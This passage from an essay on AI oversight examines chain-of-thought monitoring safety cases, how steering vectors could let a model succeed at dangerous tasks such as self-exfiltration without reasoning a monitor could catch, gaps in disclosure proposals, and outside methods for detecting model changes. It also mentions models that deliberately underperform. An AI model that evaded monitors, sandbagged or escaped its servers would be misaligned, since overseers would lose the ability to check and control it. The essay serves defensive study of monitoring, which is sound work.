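A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) outlines a safety case in two parts. The developer first shows that the model can't do the dangerous task, such as copying itself out of a company's servers, without written reasoning. The developer then shows that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that made the task possible. The text can be an incomplete account of the model's thinking, as long as the model can't succeed without writing something the monitor would flag.

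Steering can reduce a model's need for written reasoning without affecting the monitor that reads it. Suppose a model completes 2 percent of the test tasks without written reasoning, and a steering vector raises this to 40 percent. The monitor may be as good as before, but the model now often succeeds without writing anything for it to check. The developer must therefore measure this success rate again with steering on.

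Schulz warns that the test can err in both directions. It overestimates the model's ability without reasoning if the model works through the problem in its answer, as the steered Llamas do. Schulz suggests allowing only a few tokens, a single letter, or code without comments. But with He and colleagues' feature, a model limited to one token would output "Let" and score zero, even if steering had also improved its unwritten reasoning. The auditor could avoid this by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted answers.

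The test underestimates ability if it doesn't bring out the model's best performance. Schulz recommends adding meaningless filler tokens, like the numbers appended to Astra's problems, and training a copy of the model to answer with only that filler. He also hypothesizes that training may expose a model that deliberately underperforms.

Training the model on a task could also test what many steering vectors would make it capable of. Adding the same vector at every token amounts to changing a constant in the network, and training that can adjust those constants could in principle learn the same change. If thorough training fails to teach the task, a fixed vector is less likely to make the model capable of it. But training can miss an existing solution, so the auditor should still test the deployed vector directly. When the weights are public, anyone can add a vector, so the safety case should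 assume the most effective one the auditor can find.

### Disclosure proposals

Several groups want developers to publish more about monitorability, but none of the proposals below explicitly covers steering. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) proposes that companies report opaque serial depth, with outside verification, for advanced internal prototypes as well as released models. Adding a fixed steering vector doesn't change this depth, so the reported figure wouldn't reveal it. A controller that fed late activations back to early layers would change the figure if the calculation included the controller.

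The proposal also suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning with its overall ability. This comparison could reveal a vector's effect, but only if the testers left steering on. The stress tests begin with a simple request to evade the monitor, then move to optimised prompts and finally to fine-tuning. They could easily include steering as another step. Reviews would take place about every six months, and a new architecture or training method might prompt an extra one, but a new vector doesn't fall into either category.

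The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers run standard monitorability evaluations and report the results in model cards, the documents that accompany a release. If the developer tested the steered model, steering might lower the reported score, but the card wouldn't necessarily give the reason. A vector added a month after release might not appear on the card. The Forum does not recommend that developers publish raw reasoning, because public scrutiny could push them to tidy it up. Without it, outsiders couldn't see for themselves that the reasoning had become shorter.

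Davies and Bearman's proposal comes closest. They ask for five disclosures:

- access to raw reasoning and architecture details for qualified third parties
- how readable the reasoning is, on a scale from 0 to 4
- results from several tests of faithfulness
- the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses
- how much the reasoning improves monitoring over actions alone

A third party with access to the steered system's raw reasoning would see that reasoning become shorter. The fifth measure should fall if steering removes useful text. Developers would also have to report important differences between the monitoring they tested and the monitoring they use in production. That rule concerns the monitor, so a developer could comply fully without mentioning a vector that changes the model. In Davies and Bearman's own review, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reported the fifth item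 fully and the other four only in part.

Adding one line to each of the three proposals would close most of this gap. In it, developers would state whether the deployed system changes activations at run time and whether the tested system made the same changes.

### What an outsider can establish

Someone who can only send queries cannot inspect activations, but can look for signs that a service has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Repeating this and comparing the averages can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Over four months, they tracked 189 services and found at least 36 likely changes. But only 23 percent of the services they checked on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return these probabilities.

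Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the tokens. They look for prompts where the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost tied, by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that get different replies. At a very low temperature, the setting that controls randomness, such a tie is extremely sensitive. If two tokens have equal scores, each appears half the time. If a change in the model raises one score by 0.01, its probability becomes

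1 / (1 + e^(−0.01/T))

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 this is 50.2 percent, which is almost impossible to notice. At T = 0.001 it is 99.995 percent, so the other token all but disappears.

Neither study tested steering. A vector that acts on the first token of every answer should shift these probabilities, but one that acts only on maths problems, or only after 256 tokens as Vitenko's does, would leave a one-token reply to "x" unchanged. Both methods need a baseline from before the change, so they can't detect a vector that has been there from the start. They also can't distinguish steering from a new system prompt, a compressed model or different hardware.

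For open-weight models, an outsider can compare the service with a trusted copy instead of a baseline. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The auditor sends each prompt to the service once and to the copy many times, scores every response by how predictable its words are to the copy, and ranks the service's response among the copy's. If the two models are the same, the ranks across many prompts spread evenly from lowest to highest. The prompts look like ordinary use, so a dishonest provider would struggle to pick out the test requests and send them to an unmodified model.

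Zhu and colleagues tried this test on models that had been compressed, fine-tuned, given a hidden system prompt or replaced outright, but not on steered models. It should work on a steered Llama that writes 83 tokens where the trusted copy writes 17. An outsider who suspected a particular published vector could add it to the trusted copy and repeat the test. If the ranks were then evenly distributed, the vector would be a plausible explanation, though other changes could have the same effect.

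Outsiders can also run the cue tests, because adding and removing a cue takes only queries. These tests measure how well outsiders can monitor the service as it stands, using whatever text the provider shows. Outsiders can't tell how much of any weakness in monitoring is due to steering, because only the provider can switch steering off.
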